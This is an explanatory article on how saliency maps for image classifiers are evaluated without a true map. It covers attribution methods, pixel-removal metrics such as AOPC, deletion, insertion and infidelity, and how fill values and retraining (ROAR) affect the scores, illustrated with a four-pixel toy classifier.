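# Evaluating saliency maps for image classifiers without ground truth: proxy metrics and their reliability

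## What does a saliency map claim, and why is there no true map to check it against?

A saliency map gives each pixel or small patch of an image a number expressing how much it mattered to an image classifier's output. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap. (Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where people look first.) People want these maps because most classifiers are deep neural networks, often with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a photograph was labeled "tabby cat" and not "sports car". A clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on diseased tissue, or a developer looking for the cause of a wrong answer, needs something easier to read than the parameters.

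### The score and the map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. Its last layer produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1, using p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all classes. A saliency map concerns one of these scores, usually that of the class the model ranked highest.

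Papers differ in the kind of score a saliency map explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, uses logits. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which brought reliability tests from psychometrics into this field, uses the softmax probability. The choice can change which pixels count as relevant. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, so the cat probability is 0.73. If blanking one pixel raises the dog logit to 2 and leaves the cat logit unchanged, that pixel is irrelevant to the cat logit, but blanking it lowers the cat probability to 0.50.

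Someone who presents a saliency map is claiming that the classifier's score for the image depended on the highlighted pixels, in roughly the proportions shown. This is a claim about the classifier, not about where the object is in the image. Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model did with the image, which Tomsett and colleagues call fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that without faithfulness, a clinician may come to trust a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, and a developer may try to fix a fault that the model does not have.

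### How the common methods produce a map

The simplest saliency method computes the gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score s would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the pixel's value, giving xi · ∂s/∂xi. Both depend only on how the score behaves very close to the image, and the score can be flat there even when a pixel matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give the example s = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the slope is about 0.034 but setting x to 0 would lower the score by 0.993.

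*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoids the flat spot by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, to the actual image. The method then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. In the example above, it returns the full 0.993.

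Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Because the grid is coarse, the enlarged map shows soft blobs and no fine detail.

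Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network, splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs according to what they contributed and keeping the total constant. Gradient times input is a special case of LRP, as *XAI for Transformers* (2022) notes, although most people class it as a gradient method. Deep Taylor decomposition, which is closely related to LRP, derives the split from a linear approximation around a reference point. It returns no negative values, so unlike gradient times input and SHAP, it cannot mark a pixel as evidence against the class.

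LIME switches patches of the image on and off at random, records the scores, fits a simple linear model to the results and reports its coefficients. SHAP is a family of approximations to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that pixel is added to the image, taken over every possible order of adding the pixels. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every subset of pixels. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels.

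Researchers also use control maps, which cannot explain any model. A control map may consist of random values or the output of an edge detector such as the Sobel filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Tomsett and colleagues tested both kinds alongside four real methods. The edge map is the more demanding control because it looks much like the output of several real methods but does not depend on the network at all. If a metric ranks it above a real method, we can tell without a true map that either the metric or the method has a problem.

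### Too complex to read off

A researcher has every weight in the network and can run the classifier on any altered copy of the image. The first obstacle to finding a true map is that networks learn non-linear combinations of pixels, which Tomsett and colleagues observe makes it hard to separate one pixel's part in the output from another's. A pixel means little without its neighbours, and convolutional networks rely on the relationships between them.

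The same team tried to get round the difficulty early on. They generated images by rules borrowed from tests of human visual reasoning, so that they could work out the correct map in advance. It worked only for very simple models, and the results gave little indication of what happened with larger models and richer data. (Others have since planted known answers in images by different means.)

If complexity were the whole trouble, a small enough model would have one correct map that everyone could agree on. It need not.

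### Four pixels, two correct maps

Consider a classifier that takes four pixels and computes

s = 0.5·x1 + 0.4·x2·x3 + 0.1·x4

for an image in which every pixel has the value 1. Removing a pixel means setting it to 0. The score is 1.0, and anyone can see the entire workings of the model in one line. Pixels 1 and 4 each add something of their own. Pixels 2 and 3 add 0.4 together, and if either is missing the other adds nothing.

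Gradient times input gives pixel 2 the value x2 · 0.4·x3 = 0.4, and gives pixel 3 the same value. The Shapley value of pixel 2 is only 0.2, because it averages the pixel's effect over all orders in which the pixels can be added. Pixel 2 raises the score by 0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes after pixel 3, and doesn't change the score in the other half.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
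|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (gradient times input) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Map B (Shapley values) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. Each value in map A is exactly how much the score drops when only that pixel is removed. Map B divides the score of 1.0 among the pixels, with equal shares for pixels that play equal parts. Treating map A's values as shares would count the joint 0.4 twice, and using map B to predict the effect of removing only pixel 2 would give half the true drop.

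A better method would not reconcile them either. Removing pixel 2, pixel 3, or both lowers the classifier's output by the same 0.4. A saliency map gives each pixel only one number, and two numbers can't each be 0.4 and also add up to 0.4.

The maps agree on pixels 1 and 4 because neither interacts with other pixels. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that attribution has a canonical definition for a linear model and becomes ambiguous when inputs interact. Interaction here refers to how the model combines the pixels, not to whether neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other in photographs.

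The choice of baseline adds further ambiguity. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline reproduces map B. If the baseline instead keeps pixel 2 at 1 and sets the other three to 0, the same method gives (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.1), because pixel 2 no longer differs between the input and the baseline, and pixel 3 receives the whole joint term. Sarpong and Commey work through a two-pixel version, s = x1·x2, and call this "disagreement without error" because each answer is valid for its own baseline.

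Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that methods such as SHAP and LIME presuppose that the model has attributions of its own to estimate. Most models were never built to have any, they argue, so a map made after the fact can only be a rationalisation. The four-pixel classifier supports the weaker conclusion that once someone has fixed the question, the answer is a fact about the function, and a map can get it wrong. For example, the map (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which swaps pixels 1 and 4, is wrong by either definition. This conclusion is closer to the view of Shanklin and colleagues, who treat faithfulness as a real relation between explanation and model that the usual definition leaves partly unspecified. "Accurately reflects the model" does not specify which altered images to compare with the original, or how to combine the comparisons into one verdict.

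### Why human annotation cannot stand in for the truth

Many evaluations use regions marked by people, such as an outline of the cat in a picture, as a substitute for the missing true map. For example, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports how many of a map's most salient pixels, and how much of its total saliency, fall inside disease regions marked by experts, both as fractions.

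Such figures measure plausibility, which is how sensible a map looks to people. Plausibility and faithfulness differ whenever the model works differently from the expert. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a network that detects cancer from irrelevant artefacts in the scan. A faithful map would highlight those artefacts and score poorly against the annotation, while a map that highlighted believable tissue would score well and hide the fault.

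If a saliency map overlaps poorly with the object's outline, the model may be relying on the wrong region or the map may be misidentifying the region the model uses, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone. Overlap would be evidence of faithfulness if we already knew that the model relied on the outlined region, but that is what the map was supposed to show. The outline is also a poor reference because it marks every pixel of a cat equally, while a classifier may need the head and hardly use the tail.

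Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, caution that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, which distorts the results of user studies that ask whether a map helped them understand it.

### What axioms can and cannot settle

Another approach is to specify properties that any reasonable method should have, instead of looking for a true map. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the mathematical definition of an attribution method admits many that do not track the importance of the inputs, so theorists add axioms, sometimes enough that only one method satisfies them all.

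Completeness, a popular axiom, requires the values in a map to add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. With an all-zero baseline, map B satisfies it in the four-pixel case, but map A does not because its values add up to 1.4. Yet every value in map A is correct as the effect of removing a single pixel. Adopting completeness means choosing to measure each pixel's share of the score difference, and the axiom gives no reason to prefer shares to the effects of single removals.

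Implementation invariance requires two networks that return the same output for every input to have identical maps, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients meet this condition because they obey the chain rule, and that LRP violates it because it uses finite differences, which do not. Whether this counts against LRP is debatable, since someone who wants to know how a particular network computed its score might want the map to depend on that network's internal structure.

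A method can also satisfy several axioms and still be worthless. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of the uniform map, which assigns every pixel the same relevance. It conserves the score, changes smoothly with the image, and does not depend on the implementation. For the four-pixel classifier, the uniform map is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). These values add up to 1.0, as completeness requires, but they don't show that pixel 1 contributes five times as much as pixel 4.

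Adding the axiom that a pixel with no influence on the score must receive zero would exclude it. Together with completeness, symmetry and linearity, that axiom singles out the Shapley value. But the Shapley value is unique only after someone has decided how to score an image with missing pixels. As Sarpong and Commey stress, the axioms leave that decision open, and different decisions give different Shapley values.

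Strong axioms can also leave little room for methods to differ. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that for smooth models any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the no-influence axiom equals the gradient times the difference between image and baseline, plus a remainder. In the four-pixel classifier, with the gradient taken at the image itself, the remainder is the difference between the two maps, −0.2 for pixel 2 and −0.2 for pixel 3. They also bound the remainder by the model's curvature, so all such methods give nearly the same map for a nearly linear model. They worry that gradient times input tends to behave like an edge detector, and that every method satisfying the axioms may share this defect. But the bound also grows with the number of pixels, so it leaves room for methods to behave quite differently on a large, strongly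 curved network.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that no axiom can establish faithfulness, and that researchers have to estimate it by running the method on a given model and dataset. Researchers do this with proxy metrics, each of which tests something that should be true of a good map. For example, blanking the pixels the map rates highest should make the classifier's score drop sharply. Fresz and colleagues warn that these metrics may be unreliable because, like the saliency methods, they are often based on intuition. Choosing what to test again means choosing a question, so which of two maps scores better depends on the metric.

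Evaluating a saliency map involves a model, a saliency method and a saliency metric. The model is the classifier, a fixed function from images to class scores. The method takes the model and an image and produces a map, and the metric takes the model and the map and produces a number for the map's quality. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", the map highlights a litter box beside the animal, and the map gets a low score on the metric. The model may in fact rely on litter boxes, in which case the map is faithful and the low score is wrong. Or it may rely on the cat, in which case the method has put the relevance in the wrong place and the low score is deserved. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and Tomsett and colleagues consider model, method and metric so tightly coupled that it is very hard to trace an odd score to its source.

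## How do metrics that remove pixels score a saliency map?

Removing the pixels that a classifier's "cat" score depends on should lower the score, while removing irrelevant pixels should barely change it. Many proxy metrics for faithfulness rely on this intuition. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe it in causal terms, saying that removing the "cause" forces the model to change its decision. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, more cautiously call the effect of removing a feature "a proxy notion of importance".

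These metrics remove a pixel by overwriting it with a fill value, such as black or the dataset mean, because the network requires a value at every position. The choice of fill value affects the results.

The four-pixel classifier, s = 0.5·x1 + 0.4·x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, is small enough to compute each metric by hand, again with every pixel at 1 and a fill value of 0. Map A, (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), lists the effect of removing each pixel alone, and map B, (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), lists the Shapley values. Whether a metric can give these maps different scores depends on what information it uses from a map. Some metrics use only the order of the pixels, some use each pixel's value, and some add up the values of a group of pixels and compare the total with the effect of removing the whole group.

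### Metrics that use only the order

One of the earliest procedures comes from the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues that introduced LRP. They worked with binary images and flipped pixels in order of relevance. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to color photographs. They rank small regions of the image by relevance, overwrite the top one, record the class score, then overwrite the next, and continue for L steps without restoring anything. This is the MoRF order, most relevant first. If f is the class score and x(k) is the image after k removals, the area over the perturbation curve is

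AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x(0)) − f(x(k))], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L,

averaged over the images in the dataset. A map that puts the important pixels first makes the score fall steeply, so a larger AOPC is better. In the LeRF order, least relevant first, the formula stays the same but a smaller AOPC is better, because the pixels that go first should hardly matter.

In the four-pixel classifier, maps A and B both rank pixel 1 first, pixels 2 and 3 tied, and pixel 4 last. Pixels 2 and 3 have the same role in the classifier, so it doesn't matter how we break the tie.

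| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, MoRF | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score, LeRF | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under MoRF, the drops from the original score are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. They add up to 3.3, and dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 0.66. Under LeRF, the drops add up to 2.1, so the AOPC is 0.42. Both maps get these same two scores, as would (100, 2, 2, 1) or any other map that ranks the pixels in the same order. AOPC does penalize an obvious mistake. The map (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which swaps pixels 1 and 4, scores worse under both MoRF (0.42) and LeRF (0.66).

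But neither correct map gets the highest possible MoRF score. Once pixels 1 and 2 are gone, removing pixel 3 changes nothing, so removing pixel 4 before pixel 3 gives a better score, 0.68. Integrated gradients produces a map with an equally good order, (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.1), if its baseline keeps pixel 2 at 1. The same map does worse under LeRF, with 0.48 against 0.42, because pixel 2 is removed first, which lowers the classifier's output by 0.4. AOPC assumes that a good ranking predicts the effect of removing each pixel from an image that has already lost others. Maps A and B were not designed to predict that, so a map that gives no relevance to one of two interacting pixels can beat them.

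Samek and colleagues used regions of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and filled them with random noise. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they were interested only in how a map ranks the most relevant regions. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, they compared LRP with a gradient method, with deconvolution (an older way of passing a signal back through the network) and with a random order. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. On one of them, SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than the random order. The classifier in that test had been trained on a different dataset, MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients did poorly because they describe the classifier's function in a part of the input space where training had not shaped it properly.

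These experiments also showed that AOPC depends on the dataset and the network as well as the map. The gap between the saliency methods and the random order was much smaller on the two datasets of cluttered scenes, where evidence for the class lies almost everywhere, than on ImageNet photographs of objects. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images, AOPC tracked the network's accuracy during training. An AOPC of 0.3 on one model and dataset therefore can't be compared directly with 0.3 on another. It is more useful to compare a map's AOPC with that of a random order on the same images.

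### Deletion, insertion and segments

Petsiuk and colleagues use the same MoRF procedure in a metric called deletion. They plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve, so a lower value is better. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write it for one image as an average:

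Deletion = 1/L · Σ f(x(k)), summed over k = 1, …, L.

When deletion is written this way, AOPC equals L/(L + 1) times the difference between the original score and deletion. For maps A and B, deletion is 0.175, and 0.8 × (1 − 0.175) gives 0.66 again. The two metrics therefore rank maps identically if they use the same fill value, steps and kind of score. In practice these choices often differ; for example, Gevaert and colleagues record logits, while Petsiuk and colleagues record probabilities.

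Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and puts the original pixels back, most relevant first. The result is again the area under the curve, but now a higher value is better, because a good map should bring the class back quickly. As Gevaert and colleagues observe, inserting the k most relevant pixels produces the same image as removing all the others. With one fill value for both, insertion is therefore the LeRF curve read from right to left. In the four-pixel classifier, the score climbs through 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. (Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred starting image for insertion and a constant fill value for deletion, so in their results the two curves do not match up in this way.)

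Deletion assumes that the top-ranked pixels are necessary for the model's prediction, while insertion assumes that they are sufficient on their own. The same small set of pixels can't always meet both conditions. If a photograph shows two cats and either is enough for the model to predict "cat", removing one barely lowers the model's score for that label, while showing only one restores it. A map that ranks all the pixels of one cat first would therefore do well on insertion and poorly on deletion.

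*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion tests the model on images close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it, in this case with a completely black image. The paper also reports that insertion favors spread-out maps, because they add more secondary information early. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with maps of varying coarseness from the paper's own method, sharper maps scored better on deletion and more diffuse ones on insertion. The paper gives this as the reason its method excels at deletion, while RISE, the saliency method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the two metrics, excels at insertion. The argument about distance is weaker if deletion runs to the end, because it then finishes at the blank image where insertion began. It is strongest for short runs, such as those within the 15% limit that Gevaert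 and colleagues set to keep images from drifting too far from the training data.

Iterative removal of features (IROF), which Rieger and Hansen proposed in 2020, applies the MoRF idea to segments. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into segments of similar pixels, and each segment gets the average relevance of its pixels. The evaluator then removes whole segments, most relevant first, plots the class score as a fraction of its original value, and measures the area over the curve, where a larger area is better. IROF uses the relevance of individual pixels only to rank the segments.

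IROF's own assumption is that the pixels in a patch work together, so it makes sense to remove them together. If pixels 2 and 3 of the four-pixel classifier form one patch, removing it takes out their joint term of 0.4 in one step, which avoids the problem of a removal that has no effect. If they fall into different patches, the problem remains. Gevaert and colleagues' formula for a patch's relevance also sums absolute values, so a patch with strong evidence against the class would rank near the top, even though removing it might raise the score.

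### Metrics that use the value of each pixel

Single-pixel correlation compares the size of each pixel's relevance with the size of its effect. The evaluator removes one pixel, records the fall in the score, restores the pixel and moves on to the next. If R is the list of relevances and Δ the list of falls, with Δi = f(x) − f(x without pixel i), then the metric for one image is their Pearson correlation:

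F = ρ(R, Δ).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. In the four-pixel classifier, the falls are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. These are the same as the values of map A, so A gets 1.00. Map B gets 0.78, and the map with pixels 1 and 4 swapped gets −0.78.

Using the metric assumes that a pixel's relevance should be proportional to the change in the classifier's output when only that pixel is removed. Map A defines relevance this way, so its perfect score follows from the definition and is not evidence that A explains the classifier better than B. Because the metric is a correlation, doubling every value in a map or adding the same constant to each leaves F unchanged. The uniform map gets no score because a correlation is undefined unless the values in both lists vary.

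Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described this metric in words and first applied it mostly to tabular data rather than photographs. They were comparing LIME and SHAP with their own type of network, which adds up separate contributions from its features, so setting a feature's coefficient to zero removes that feature cleanly. They warned that removal is not always meaningful for other models, and that with a convolutional network one can only simulate it using black or averaged pixels. Tomsett and colleagues wrote the metric as the formula above and still used it on a convolutional network. To save computation, they removed only 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, chosen at random and kept the same for every image.

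Average Drop uses pixel values differently. The 2018 paper on Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, introduced it. The evaluator scales the map so that its values lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it, which darkens each pixel according to how little relevance it has. If Y is the class score for the full image and O the score for the darkened one, then

Average Drop = 100/N · Σ max(0, Y − O)/Y, summed over N images,

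and lower is better. Like insertion, Average Drop assumes that the relevant pixels are enough to keep the score up. Dividing map A by its largest value gives (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2), and the classifier's score for the darkened image is 0.776, a drop of 22%. Map B leads to a drop of 42%. A wins here because it dims pixels 2 and 3 less, which has little to do with the accuracy of either map. The uniform map darkens nothing, so it has a drop of 0%, the best possible result. Average Drop by itself can't separate a map that finds the evidence from one that highlights everything.

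### Metrics that add the values up

Removing a pixel can have little effect on its own but a large effect when other pixels are removed too. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found this when comparing integrated gradients with occlusion, the method that removes pixels one at a time and produces map A in the four-pixel case, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. On an image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better describes the effect of many pixels together.

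To test this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A saliency method has it if, for every set S of n pixels, the relevances in the set add up to the fall in the score when all n go at once:

Σ Ri over S = f(x) − f(x without S).

For n = 1, the property describes map A. When n is the total number of pixels, it becomes completeness, which map B satisfies. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study satisfies the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel can't capture interactions between pixels.

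Since no method can satisfy the property for every n, they measure how closely each method satisfies it. For each image, they draw 100 random sets of n pixels and calculate the Pearson correlation between the summed relevance of each set and the drop in the score when its pixels are removed. They average this over about a thousand images and repeat it for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of the pixels. A higher correlation is better. At n = 1, this estimates single-pixel correlation. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion declined as n grew, and they recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for studying how features act together.

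Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed other changes besides setting pixels to a fixed value. Let I be a random change, subtracted from the image, and φ the map. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in the score that the map predicts and the change that occurs:

INFD = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

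Lower infidelity is better. Both metrics assume that relevance is additive, but infidelity also requires the sums to have the right size. Doubling map A leaves its single-pixel correlation at 1.00 but raises its infidelity for single removals from 0 to 0.145. Because size matters, it is important to know what a map's values stand for. The formula multiplies φ by the change in each pixel, which suits a gradient. Values such as SHAP's already include that change, so using them unchanged would count it twice. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds separately. In the four-pixel case every change is 1 or 0, so the distinction has no effect.

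Map B correctly predicts a fall of 0.4 when pixels 2 and 3 are removed together, while map A predicts 0.8. The table below compares the maps over all pixel sets of each size.

| Pixels removed at once | Correlation, map A | Correlation, map B | Infidelity, map A | Infidelity, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
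| 4 | – | – | 0.160 | 0 |

Map A scores better when we remove pixels one at a time, and map B scores better when we remove three or more together, which matches what Ancona and colleagues found on real networks. (We can't compute a correlation for all four pixels, because there is only one such set.) For pairs, the result depends on how we measure the error. Map A has one error of 0.4, on pixels 2 and 3, while map B has four errors of 0.2, on the pairs that contain just one of those pixels. The squared errors have the same total, so the maps tie on infidelity, but B has the better correlation. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for some model and input, as the correlations for one and two pixels do here.

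Yeh and colleagues generalize this result by proving which map minimizes infidelity for a given choice of changes. If the changes remove one pixel at a time, the best map is the occlusion map (map A in the example). If they remove sets of pixels chosen with probabilities from the theory of Shapley values, the best map consists of the Shapley values (map B). For vanishingly small changes to single pixels, the best map is the gradient, and for a single jump from the image to a baseline, it is any map that satisfies completeness. A finding that SHAP has lower infidelity than occlusion may therefore show little more than that the test removed pixels in large groups.

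Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches instead of scattered pixels. They argue that removing scattered pixels from a photograph destroys little information, because the neighbouring pixels still carry most of it. This objection should apply even more strongly to single-pixel correlation, where all the neighbours remain. Gevaert and colleagues similarly adapted Sensitivity-n to segments and report a better signal-to-noise ratio on high-dimensional datasets. Both changes rely on an assumption about the size and shape of the features that the model uses. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels to avoid that assumption, and noted that one pixel of a 32 by 32 image covers about the same share of the picture as a 9 by 9 region of a typical ImageNet photograph.

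### One map or a whole method

Gevaert and colleagues distinguish metrics that need only a finished map from those that have to run the saliency method again. AOPC, deletion, insertion, IROF, single-pixel correlation, Sensitivity-n and infidelity need only the classifier, the image and the map, so they can even score a map drawn by hand. The same is true of each term in Average Drop, although the name refers to the mean over many images.

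The published formulas for AOPC and single-pixel correlation also average over the dataset, which turns scores for individual maps into a score for the method. Tomsett and colleagues stress the difference because someone acting on one prediction needs to know whether the map for that image is faithful, and a good average doesn't guarantee it. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) can only score a method, because it removes the top-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls.

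The number of classifier runs needed to score one map also varies. AOPC and deletion need one run per step, IROF one per segment, and Sensitivity-n and infidelity one per sampled set of pixels. An exact single-pixel correlation needs one run for every pixel in the image.

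## How does the way pixels are removed change the score?

Replacing a pixel with a fill value removes the pixel's information and introduces the fill value as new input. Either change can lower the classifier's score. As more pixels are replaced, the image also moves outside the training distribution, where training did not shape the classifier's response. The score drop measured by AOPC or deletion therefore reflects both the lost evidence and the classifier's reaction to the artefacts of replacement.

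In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean color. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained the same architecture from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so lost information can explain only a small part of the first network's drop in accuracy.

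Blacking out part of an image pushes a network's outputs toward unrelated classes and makes the network worse at using the remaining pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this problem missingness bias. It affects saliency methods as well as metrics, because LIME and similar methods also remove parts of the image. In the paper's tests, the bias made LIME's maps inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

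### What each fill value rewards

Suppose, for example, that a strip of six pixels crosses an edge, with three black pixels (0) followed by three white ones (1). The table shows how much each pixel's value changes when the evaluator removes only that pixel. The blur here averages a pixel with its immediate neighbours, and the last row uses only the neighbours.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
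| Original value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change with black fill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change with mean fill (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change with blur | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Change with average of neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing pixels with black favors maps that highlight bright regions, because pixels that are already black don't change and so can't lower the classifier's score, even if the classifier relies on them. If a classifier recognises a black cat by its dark fur, a map that correctly marks the fur gets no credit for it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives zero to black pixels, so this test would not reveal that it had missed the fur.

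Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found that a saliency method does not always do best when its baseline matches the metric's fill value. In their test, which filled removed pixels with zeros, RISE did better with a matching baseline, but integrated gradients did better with a different one.

Mean fill affects black and white pixels alike, but it barely changes mid-tone pixels and leaves a visible border around every hole. Gevaert and colleagues note that masking can introduce high-frequency artefacts, or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A compact map produces one hole, while a map with scattered high values produces many small ones, and this speckle may lower the score by itself. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this effect "pixel isolation". The paper adds random masks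 to a comparison of saliency methods to show that isolation contributes to the fall in score alongside the loss of information.

Replacing pixels with random noise avoids favoring one brightness, but the noise adds its own contrast, and the score depends on the random draw. Tomsett and colleagues found that switching between mean and random colors changed their scores considerably.

Replacing pixels with a blurred version of the image changes little except near edges, which favors maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. A wider blur also changes pixels farther from edges. Replacing a pixel with the average of its neighbors has the same effect when pixels are removed one at a time. But if three adjacent white pixels on a black background are removed together, only black neighbors remain to average, and all three turn black. Fills that reconstruct missing pixels from their surroundings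 therefore favor maps whose high values form clumps.

Generative models can fill the removed area with something more realistic, so the picture may look ordinary. But the model might restore the cat's ear that the evaluator wanted to remove, so the score depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Even a plausible picture can mislead the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, used a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts and removed pixels in MoRF order. Integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but then the decline stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a network, and observes that occlusion and LRP did not lead to them.

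In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) considered fills ranging from the mean color to diffusion inpainting. Different fills led to contradictory rankings of saliency methods, and the choice between MoRF and LeRF made the disagreement worse. They proposed using both orders together. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels any part of the fall that depends only on how many pixels are removed.

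The four-pixel classifier shows another benefit of subtraction. The map (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.1) scored higher than maps A and B under MoRF alone, but its AOPC differs by only 0.20 between the two orders, compared with 0.24 for A and B, so subtraction ranks it below them. However, subtraction doesn't cancel artefacts that depend on the shape of the removed region, which usually differs between the two orders.

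### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues argued that a fill value is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it that way. Their method, ROAR, therefore trains new networks from random starting weights on images in which the mean color replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. The ranking comes from the original network's saliency maps, and the test images are altered in the same way. A larger fall in accuracy means a better saliency method.

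"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" evaluated 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, retraining five networks for every combination of variant, removal level and dataset. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on the way back) all did worse than a random order and no better than the Sobel edge filter. The same maps had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than both controls, but plain SmoothGrad, which averages such maps, did not.

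The test measures the accuracy of new networks, but the maps explain the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and defend the test by interpreting each possible result. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

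The second possibility means that a faithful map can score poorly. If a classifier relies on litter boxes and the maps correctly highlight them, a new network trained without the boxes can learn to recognise the cat itself. Accuracy then stays high, and the method gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several removal levels would reveal a sharp drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone. That drop shows which features the dataset contains, but not which of them the original network used.

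Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because, they argue, it can only assess how well a method finds features that are informative in the data, whereas the methods they were testing are meant to explain a particular model. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, interprets ROAR in the same way.

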